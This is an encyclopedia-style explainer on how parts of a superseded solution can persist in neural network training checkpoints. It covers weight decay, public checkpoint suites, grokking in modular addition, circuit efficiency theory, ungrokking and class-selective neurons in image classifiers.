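# Leftover components of superseded mechanisms in neural network training checkpoints

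## How a network can replace one solution with another, and what may be left behind

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step, and a network that solves a task one way early in training may solve it another way later. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Leftover components are parts of the earlier method that researchers can still detect after the network has switched to the later one.

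A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of weights, neurons or attention heads that together carry out one identifiable computation. It has been superseded if it once determined the network's outputs on the training data but no longer does. Leftover components of superseded mechanisms matter to anyone trying to work out what a finished network does from its weights, because a part with no role in the present mechanism can look puzzling, or like noise, until someone examines the stage of training where it did have a role. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys a field whose researchers take this approach, asking how a circuit formed and which other circuits it had to "compete with and replace along the way".

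### Training and weight decay

Engineers train networks by gradient descent. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong that output was. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each next token. The loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. For every weight w, calculus then yields a gradient g, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Each training step moves the weight a little the other way:

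w ← w − η · g

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Practical optimisers rescale g according to its recent history, but the principle is the same. The rule only makes small changes to the weights. It has no operation for deleting an old solution and installing a new one, so whatever the updates don't change stays as it was.

Most large training runs add a second pressure, weight decay. Each step also multiplies every weight by one minus the learning rate times a decay coefficient λ:

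w ← (1 − η · λ) · w − η · g

Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* lists a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 for that one-billion-parameter language model. At the peak rate, weight decay therefore multiplies a weight by 0.99996 at each step. A weight with no gradient would halve in about 17,300 steps, and less than 2 per cent of it would remain after 100,000. The run lasted about 1.45 million steps, but decay slows as engineers lower the learning rate during training. At a tenth of the peak rate, halving takes 173,000 steps.

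A weight that still has a gradient can avoid decaying to zero. It settles where the gradient and weight decay balance, at −g = λ · w, where g is the loss gradient and λ is the decay coefficient. If a leftover component holds steady through a long stretch of training with weight decay, the gradient may still support it, or the learning rate may have fallen so low that decay barely acts.

### Checkpoints and the public suites

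A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment of training. With a series of them, researchers can follow a single component from its first appearance to the end of the run. Outside researchers can do this with three public families of language models.

EleutherAI, an open research group, released the Pythia models for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on text in the same order. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, covering the random starting weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, and every 1,000th step.

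The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo models. The first paper on them, *OLMo* (2024), announced more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and Ai2 has since released newer generations. Ai2 also made OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a small component called a router sends every token to 8 of 64 subnetworks, called experts, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for any one token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). OLMoE has 244 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart.

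| Model | Training text | Tokens in training | Spacing of checkpoints | First checkpoint after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | the Pile | 300 billion | doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | step 1 (2 million tokens) |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | Dolma 1.7 | 3.05 trillion | every 1,000 steps | step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM and Dolma 1.7 | 5.1 trillion | every 5,000 steps | step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) |

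The last column matters most for leftovers. Xu (2026) warns in *When Do Attention Circuits Form* that a curve drawn from these checkpoints starts at the first published checkpoint, which may come well after the development itself began. Pythia has about 20 checkpoints from its first 20 billion training tokens, while OLMoE's record only starts at that point. If a mechanism formed and was superseded in OLMoE before then, researchers can find what remained of it but can't observe it in operation.

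Ai2 later filled part of the gap for a newer model with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which offers 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. These checkpoints come from a second run with the same starting weights. Large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, so the second run differs from the original, and a head that forms at step 3,000 of the rerun may have a different history in the official model. For the larger OLMo 3 7B, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports checkpoints roughly every 4 billion tokens, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) also uses the model's step 0 checkpoint.

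Few studies use every available checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with gaps of 10,000 steps after step 3,000, and *Output Dilution* (2026) uses 11 of OLMoE's 244. A mechanism that appears and disappears between two of the chosen checkpoints leaves no sign in such a study unless some part of it remains afterward.

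### Layers, heads and the residual stream

All these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 16 in Pythia 1B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each position as a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

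A typical layer contains a block of ordinary neurons and a set of attention heads. The heads carry information between positions. For the token at position i, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares A that sum to one. It then adds to the stream

h(i) = W_O · W_V · Σ_j A(i, j) · x(j)

where x(j) is the stream at position j and W_V and W_O are matrices of learned weights. Where a head attends (A) and what it passes on (W_O · W_V) depend on different weights, so training can alter one and keep the other.

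The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A new head can therefore start contributing while an old one continues as before. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Several types of attention head recur in studies of training. An n-gram head helps predict the next token from a fixed short sequence. After "the Associated", for instance, it raises the score of "Press". The shortest patterns, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", need no head because the direct path from a token's vector to the final matrix can learn them. Some heads handle sequences with a gap, such as "neither … nor". Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) group these with n-grams as "multigrams" in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention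 Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*.

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is. In "The cat sat", it copies information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat".

An induction head depends on that record. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". At the second "cat", the head attends to the first "sat", because that token carries the record "the token before this one was cat", and copies "sat" into the prediction. The computation takes two heads in different layers, with the previous-token head in the earlier layer. Unlike an n-gram head, an induction head stores no table of phrases, so it also works on sequences of random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues use to define it.

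An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, regardless of the content. Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its attention somewhere. Sinks are therefore a natural place to look for heads that no longer perform an earlier function, though a head can be a sink without ever having had one.

Ablation tests what a component contributes by removing it and measuring the effect on the network's performance. The simplest version sets an attention head's output to zero before it enters the residual stream. Other versions replace the output with its average over many inputs, or with the head's output on a different input. The rest of the network keeps its weights and runs as usual. If an ablation changes nothing, that suggests the component did not matter for those inputs, though this inference has known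 weaknesses.

### A worked example

A hypothetical small transformer trains on short news items that each mention an organisation twice, as in "The Associated Mills plant will close. Workers at the Associated …". The loss covers only the last word of the second mention. That word is "Press" in seven items out of ten and the last word of a firm's name, such as "Mills", in the rest.

Early on, the network's only useful component is an n-gram head that adds 3 to the score of "Press" after "the Associated". The network answers "Press" every time and is right in 70 per cent of cases. Later an induction head forms, which adds 5 to the score of whatever word followed "Associated" at the first mention. In the item about the mills, "Mills" now scores 5 and "Press" 3, and softmax over these two words gives "Mills" a probability of 88 per cent. The network has gone from always answering "Press" to copying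 from the context, although the weights in the n-gram head have not changed.

Removing the old head would not change any word the network chooses, but it would raise the probability of "Mills" from 88 to 99 per cent. The head therefore does slight harm in this example, and further training will tend to reduce its contribution even without weight decay, though other outcomes are possible.

The old head's output might also drift into a direction of the residual stream that neither the later layers nor the final matrix reads, so the head would keep writing to no effect. Or a third head might learn to subtract 3 from the score for "Press" whenever the text contains an earlier mention to copy from, which would cancel the old head's output on every training item. On an item with no earlier mention, the induction head would have nothing to copy and the third head would not subtract, so the network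 would answer "Press" again. Training could also keep the old head's attention pattern and change only what the head passes on. At "Associated" the head already attends to the token before, "the", and an induction circuit needs a head that attends one token back.

### Four states of a leftover

These four futures correspond to four states a leftover may be in. A leftover is decaying if its strength is still shrinking as training continues. Strength here means whatever a researcher can track across checkpoints, such as the size of a head's weights or of its contribution to a score. A leftover is inert if it persists at a steady strength but affects no output that anyone has tested. It is dormant if it has no net effect on familiar inputs, those from the training distribution, but can still determine outputs under other conditions, such as on unfamiliar inputs. It is reused if it now contributes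 to the mechanism that replaced the old one.

| State | Strength over time | Effect of removal on familiar inputs | Effect on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying | falls from one checkpoint to the next | small, and smaller at each later checkpoint | may still produce old behaviour, but ever more weakly |
| Inert | steady | none | none in any test so far |
| Dormant | steady, or nearly so | no net effect | can bring back the old behaviour; removal abolishes it |
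| Reused | steady or growing, sometimes in a changed form | the new mechanism works worse or fails | supports the new mechanism wherever that mechanism still operates |

Inert and dormant leftovers look the same on familiar inputs, because both hold steady and removing either does not hurt performance. The label "inert" is therefore always provisional, since testing another kind of input could show that the component is dormant. A single checkpoint also cannot show whether a weak component is on its way to zero or has settled at a low level. Only earlier checkpoints can show whether a head that looks reused at the end of training did the same work from the beginning, in which case it is not a leftover.

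A component might also lose half its strength and still produce the old answer whenever the new mechanism produces no answer. It counts as decaying as long as it keeps shrinking, even though for now it behaves like a dormant component.

A component's state can also change during training. Weight decay could shrink a dormant head's weights toward zero over a few hundred thousand steps. An inert head that is still intact could be reused if it is the easiest component to adapt for a later mechanism, and a reused head can lose its new function too. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different states for the same head if one examined it at step 10,000 and the other at step 100,000.

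## The view that training removes the old solution

According to one view, weight decay removes leftover components. Once a better mechanism takes over, the gradient no longer maintains the old one, so its weights shrink. On this view, every leftover in a checkpoint is still decaying because the checkpoint was saved too early in the run, and more training would remove it.

The idea goes back to research on grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a small transformer computes after it groks, and used this to separate the new solution from the old one throughout training.

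### Addition modulo 113

The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step equals one epoch (a pass through the training data). The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

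A memorised table of 3,830 answers would explain the early behaviour. The later behaviour needs an algorithm, and the one Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

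cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The output matrices then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The right answer gets the maximum score of 1 because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. For 50 + 80, the wrong answer 9, which is off by 8, scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer, 17. But at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network adds up five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so a wrong answer's high scores at some frequencies are offset by low scores at others. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 9 would score about 1.4.

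### Restricted and excluded loss

A Fourier transform rewrites the network's scores over all the pairs as a sum of waves. Researchers can delete some of these waves and compute the loss again. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain, so it measures how well the new algorithm does alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are deleted, so it measures how well the rest of the network can fit the training data. A memorised table should spread over all 56 distinct frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should have little effect on its performance.

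With these two measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

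Excluded loss, the training loss measured with the key frequencies removed, rises during circuit formation, long before test accuracy jumps. The full network's training loss stays flat over the same period. By the start of cleanup, the memorised solution can no longer fit the training data by itself, so the cleanup phase removes the leftover of a solution that has already been superseded.

The leftover component still adds wrong scores on pairs outside the training set. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies at checkpoints during training, accuracy improved, so the network had a working general algorithm before training removed the noise that hid it. This is the best evidence for the removal view, because the old component interferes with the new one and its decline explains the jump in test accuracy.

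Removal of the memorised table can continue after excluded loss levels off. Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, and a table that has shrunk until it is useless would score about the same as one that has vanished. Evidence that removal continues comes from the weights, whose sum of squares falls sharply during cleanup while the embedding and output weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Excluded loss also relies on the assumption that memorisation spreads evenly over the frequencies. If the table used the key frequencies more than the others, deleting them would damage the table too, and the measure would understate how much of it survived.

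A measure that changes before grokking may only reflect memorisation. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined 179 runs that grokked, and in all of them the network memorised its training set first. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore also change before test accuracy does. Restricted loss is better supported because Nanda and colleagues had independent evidence for the circuit it tracks, including ablations of the key frequencies that ruined performance. However, they chose those frequencies by examining the finished network.

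Weight decay seems to drive the removal in these networks. The networks didn't grok without it or some other regularisation (pressure toward simpler solutions), and excluded loss never rose in a typical run without weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also produce grokking. With a dropout rate of 0.5, networks answered more than 99.95 per cent of test pairs correctly, but their embeddings stayed spread over many frequencies, unlike those of networks trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout favours redundancy and that these networks needed longer training.

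### Whether the shrinking part is the old solution

Weight decay shrinks weights whether or not a network finds a new solution, so a comparison group helps. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares 29 transformers that grokked with seven runs that memorised their training set and never generalised. It measures the effective rank of the weights feeding the neurons, roughly the number of independent directions those weights use. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60 per cent in the networks that grokked and by only 15 to 23 per cent in the others. The larger fall is therefore associated with reaching the general solution, as expected under the removal view.

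*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a standard physical model of magnetism, reports a similar pattern outside arithmetic. Many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network was grokking. Its structure changed only slightly after that.

Neither result shows that the lost directions or neurons belonged to a memorising mechanism, and in at least one case the discarded parts belonged to a generalising circuit. *MINAR* (2026) follows a network as it learns the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. The network generalised almost immediately, and by epoch 1,000 it contained a circuit that worked on unseen cases but was much larger than the final one. Regularisation then pruned connections that the circuit had needed early in training, until a minimal circuit remained around epoch 3,000. So a fall in weight size or rank can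 also come from a generalising solution becoming more compact.

The shrinking also takes time. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured how closely each network's circuit resembled its final form, using 32 seeds (random starting points) per task. The networks completed half of the reorganisation that followed grokking a median of 350 steps after the jump in test accuracy, and 90 per cent a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps after it, depending on the task. A checkpoint saved at the jump would therefore contain much structure that was about to change.

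### What remains in the finished network

When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything outside the key frequencies from the finished network, its loss fell by 70 per cent, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. Four other seeds gave reductions of 70 to 74 per cent. The absolute change is tiny, with the average probability that the network assigns to wrong answers falling from about 0.24 in a million to 0.07 in a million. But the deletion should make no difference if training had removed the old solution completely, so the finished network still contains something other than the new algorithm, and it does slight harm.

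Two other ablations suggest that this is not the last of the memorised table. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons compute, to a good approximation, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. They replaced those neurons' activity with the polynomial alone, which would have deleted any memorised residue in them, and loss rose by 3 per cent. A stricter ablation kept only the polynomial terms that represent the sum a + b, and loss fell by 77 per cent. The terms it removed from the polynomials are by-products of multiplying sines and cosines, so they seem to come from the new circuit itself. This is not conclusive, because the stricter ablation also affected the 79 neurons that the milder one had left alone, and those might contain something older.

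In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found much the same effect in networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. The general algorithm there uses matrices instead of angles. When they kept only the two components of the scores that the algorithm predicts, test loss fell by 70 per cent. They also report that deleting the remaining 15 per cent of the scores left loss unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 per cent fall. They do not trace the remaining part to memorisation either.

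The second residue in the addition network is a sixth frequency. The embedding represents six frequencies strongly, but later layers make significant use of only five, and the map from neurons to scores shows no sign of the sixth. The general algorithm requires a clean wave at one frequency, whereas a memorised table should spread over many, so this apparent vestige may be an abandoned piece of the new solution, or a frequency that happened to be large at the start of training. Nanda and colleagues did not show that it ever helped determine the network's outputs, so it may not be a leftover.

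The sixth frequency poses another problem for the removal view. At this run's settings, a weight with no support from the gradient would halve about every 700 epochs, and training lasted 40,000. If the sixth frequency did nothing, it should have disappeared long before the end. The gradient probably still supports it somewhat, through an effect too small for the analysis to detect.

Neither residue has been shown to come from memorisation. This favours the removal view, since nobody has found a surviving piece of the memorised table in these networks. But it also means that the best-known examples of leftover components in a grokked network can't be used to learn how the removal of an old solution ends.

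### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues described the removal and tied it to weight decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered a theory of why the memorised solution loses. Training minimises a sum of two costs:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once a circuit answers every training example correctly, larger scores make its answers more confident and lower the prediction loss further. But larger scores need larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting weight norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

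On this account, grokking occurs only when a general solution and a memorising one both fit the training data, and the general one is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two hand-built lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When all three conditions held, test loss fell after a delay. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss stayed high, and when both tables' strengths could grow equally fast, there was no delay.

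The amount of data determines which solution is more efficient. A memorised table needs more weight for every added example, while the addition algorithm needs no change. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that the Fourier algorithm accounted for nearly all their output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising ones didn't. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the algorithm becomes more efficient than the table.

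Does the less efficient circuit vanish, or only shrink? Here the theory is less friendly to complete removal than the usual summary of it suggests. Suppose a circuit needs weight norm P to produce scores of standard size, and w^(1/κ) · P to produce scores w times as large. The exponent κ plays the part of depth, because scaling all the weights of a κ-layer network by a constant c scales its output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues proved that if all the circuits give the same scores on the training data, the best solution depends on κ:

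- if κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit keeps any weight;
- if κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

Their simulation of grokking set κ to 1.2 and made the memorising table need twice the parameter norm of the general one to produce output of the same strength. The exponent is then −3, so at the optimum the memorising table keeps one eighth of the strength of the general one. This leftover is permanent because the gradient and weight decay balance at that level.

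The measurements look more like the second case, although real networks have more than one layer, which seems to favour the first case and full removal. When Varma and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the ratio of the algorithm's contribution to the memorised one changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, and neither dropped out at any point. Near the critical size, the two could coexist at the end of training. Out of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six finished with middling test accuracy. With plenty of data, the memorised share may be too small to matter, but it would still be present.

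These measurements may be inaccurate because nobody has worked out how the networks memorise. Varma and colleagues subtract the Fourier algorithm's contribution from the scores and count the rest as memorisation. They warn that this underestimates memorisation, since both circuits favour the same answer on training examples and the subtraction can remove some of the memorising circuit's contribution too. The by-products in Nanda's finished network show that the method can also overestimate it, as some of what remains after the subtraction may never have been memorisation.

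### Ungrokking

The theory predicts that a network that has learned the algorithm will switch back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorising is then the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues observed this switch, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. As the theory also predicts, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits by the same rule. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results.

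Ungrokking would be evidence against the removal view if it revived an old memorised solution, but the networks in Varma and colleagues' experiment most likely memorised for the first time during ungrokking. They had started with every possible pair, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more generalise immediately, with no separate memorising period. A test for revival would take networks that had memorised a subset and then grokked, train them on that same subset again, and check whether they memorised it faster than networks without that history. Varma and colleagues made no such comparison.

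Ungrokking does support a broader version of the removal view, in which training weakens the less efficient solution, even when it generalises better. However, networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that already had the algorithm kept that level on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues also confirmed that on the small datasets, training from the generalising network ended at a lower loss than training from scratch, so the fresh networks had settled on a worse solution. An old mechanism can therefore survive either because it is more efficient or because training never finds its replacement.

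### Later accounts of the switch

Varma and colleagues treat the two solutions as separate circuits, with weight shifting between them. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, describes the same period without assuming separate circuits. In a large enough network, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and together they form a surface of zero loss. Musat proved that close to this surface the loss gradient points almost straight at it, so the gradient keeps the network near the surface but barely moves it along. Weight decay moves the network along the surface in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. Boursier and colleagues (2026) reached a very similar conclusion in concurrent work.

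Musat's smallest example is a model with two weights that predicts w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2). This solution fits the example but fails on other sums, because it ignores the first number and doubles the second. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), reducing their squared norm from 4 to 2. The model then adds any two numbers correctly.

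This supports the removal view's claim that weight decay is central, but the weight that carried the whole old solution shrinks from 2 to 1 instead of disappearing, and it then carries half of the new solution. If larger networks behave the same way, there may be no clear answer to where the old mechanism went, because training gradually turned one solution into the other without changing the training outputs. The theory assumes squared-error loss, smooth networks and very weak weight decay, whereas the experiments on the Fourier algorithm used strong weight decay and cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. In Musat's small networks for modular addition, updates followed the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

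In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network the change happens. Their method splits a trained network's output exactly into contributions from each weight, training example and training step, plus a separate contribution from weight decay. They applied it to a transformer learning addition modulo 113. During memorisation, the decoder (the final layer, which produces the scores) had the most influence. The influence of the middle layers peaked next. In the last phase, weight decay had more influence than the training examples, and the embedding and decoder changed to fit a representation that the middle layers had already built.

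To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first layer of neurons from the grokked network into a new one with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without memorising first. They also put the final embedding and decoder into earlier checkpoints, which improved the predictions. These results complicate the view that cleanup is removal. If the outer layers have to be rebuilt around the middle ones, the jump in test accuracy comes partly from that rebuilding. The decoder, the layer most involved in memorising, ends up serving the general solution, but results for a whole layer can't show whether the same weights did both jobs. Eichin and colleagues also note that their scores are not designed to give causal explanations. They stopped training at step 1,939, when test accuracy reached 100 per cent, so much of any later cleanup would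 fall outside their record.

The strongest challenge to the link between delayed generalisation and removal of the old solution comes from networks that cannot memorise. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studied a three-layer linear network with only 170 weights, trained on data containing two features and random noise that a linear network can't fit exactly. Under weight penalties like those of weight decay, such a network can get stuck after learning one feature, because the loss has to rise slightly before it can fall further. It escapes when randomness in the training steps pushes it over that barrier. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from random starting weights, but took about 5,500 when it started in the one-feature state.

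With just 25 training examples, the same trap produced the familiar grokking curve, in which test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply. Yet the network had no memorised solution to remove. Each feature contributes an independent term to the loss, so the network keeps using the first feature after it learns the second. Ersoy and Wiesner had to put the network in the trap deliberately, and their result doesn't undermine the direct evidence from the addition networks, where researchers watched the memorised part lose its ability to fit the data. But without that kind of evidence, a delayed jump in test accuracy doesn't show that training removed anything.

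## The view that useless parts persist after their work is done

On a second view, finished networks contain conspicuous parts that mattered early in training and have had no use since. The memorised table in the addition networks needed large weights, so weight decay steadily pushed to shrink it. A part that adds little to the weight penalty may face no such pressure.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made this argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient (2023). She uses the title for the habit of examining only the finished network and explaining each feature by a purpose it seems to serve. Evolution suggests other explanations. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been a precondition for something else, as light sensing had to come before the complex eye. It may have weakened in competition with another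 feature, as eyesight can in an animal with a strong sense of smell. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function, like junk DNA. In a finished network, a side effect can look exactly like a leftover, and researchers can tell them apart only by examining earlier checkpoints.

She argues that language models may contain vestiges because they learn in stages. Early in training they behave much like n-gram models, and later they pick up more complex linguistic patterns. Parts that served the early stage could outlast it, and researchers could mistake them for crucial parts of the final model. The essay gives this as a reason to look for vestiges, but it doesn't identify any such part and so doesn't yet provide evidence that they exist.

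Saphra advises repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. For example, in her own work, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been an earlier stage that every network would eventually leave. The checkpoints ruled this out, because networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster. She adds that settling causal claims requires interventions, not just observation.

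In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a September 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, Saphra gave a possible example. Some neurons in image classifiers respond very strongly to one class of image, such as cats. She said that performance improves if researchers prevent these neurons from developing. The neurons might therefore be a "vestigial property" that developed early and has no importance in the finished network, even for recognising cats.

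### Measuring and suppressing class selectivity

Researchers measure how strongly a neuron favours one class with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

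The result Saphra described matches an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added a penalty to the loss that grew with the average selectivity index, so the network had to learn its task with less selective neurons. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, a moderate penalty lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Much stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Neither of the other two networks they tried improved. A ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and a VGG16 lost about half a percentage point of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of five.

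Leavitt and Morcos had a good reason to intervene during training. Ablating a neuron in a finished network only shows how a network that developed with that neuron performs without it. It can't show whether the network had to develop such neurons, and it can miss an important property that several neurons share.

Their result is, if anything, evidence against the view that highly selective neurons are vestigial. If a network does equally well when it never develops these neurons, they may never have had a function, in which case they would be a side effect. Showing that they are vestigial would require evidence that they once mattered.

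### Selectivity over the course of training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for that evidence in ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained ten copies on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The network has four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7, and its "neurons" are channels, each applying one learned filter across the whole image.

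Selectivity rose sharply in every module within the first epoch, and the rise was visible about a fifth of the way through that epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6, selectivity then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs and levelled off well above zero, with final averages of 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in module 6. In module 7, the last one, it stayed high, with a final average of about 0.7.

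Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons at different epochs, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. Removing selective neurons hurt accuracy more in the early epochs than later, while random ablation did about the same damage throughout. The trend was clear in modules 4 and 6 but weaker in module 5. In module 7, however, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones at every stage, which is unsurprising because the layers just before the output have to separate the classes.

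The comparison with random ablation is also a problem for the vestigial reading. In modules 4 to 6, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones at every epoch, including the early ones. So the selective neurons supported the network's decisions more at the start than later, but even then they mattered less than a typical neuron. A superseded mechanism, in the strict sense, once determined the network's outputs, and the ablations don't show that these neurons ever did.

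### Suppression from different epochs

The stronger evidence comes from training experiments. Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to modules 4 to 6 at a high strength of 20 (the best setting for ResNet18 had been 1) and varied when during training it was active.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | clearly worse, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
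| For the first four epochs only | worse at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | close to a network with no penalty |

Preventing selectivity from the start harmed the network, but delaying the suppression by one epoch avoided nearly all the damage. This is good evidence that the finished network doesn't need the high selectivity of its early and middle layers to be accurate, because it reached almost the same accuracy with selectivity suppressed for nearly the whole run. It also fits with Leavitt and Morcos's results. At strength 1, the penalty made little difference to ResNet-50 even from epoch 0, and the harm appeared at strength 5 and became clear at 10 and 20. Saphra's statement that performance improves therefore holds for moderate suppression in one network, but strong suppression from the start does damage.

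The second row of the table limits the claim that the first epoch is critical. A network that missed its selective stage caught up once the penalty was gone, so the stage doesn't have to come first. The network seems to need a period of learning without the penalty at some point.

Why the network needs selective neurons early in training is unknown. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that these neurons provide a crude shortcut. They found that early and late layers represent images in very similar ways during the first epochs, which suggests that the network is still close to linear. Skip connections, which carry one layer's output past the next, could then pass class information from early layers almost directly to the output. They propose that the network stops needing this shortcut as its layers become more different. The early similarity between layers is consistent with this explanation,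 but it doesn't show that the late layers relied on the selective neurons.

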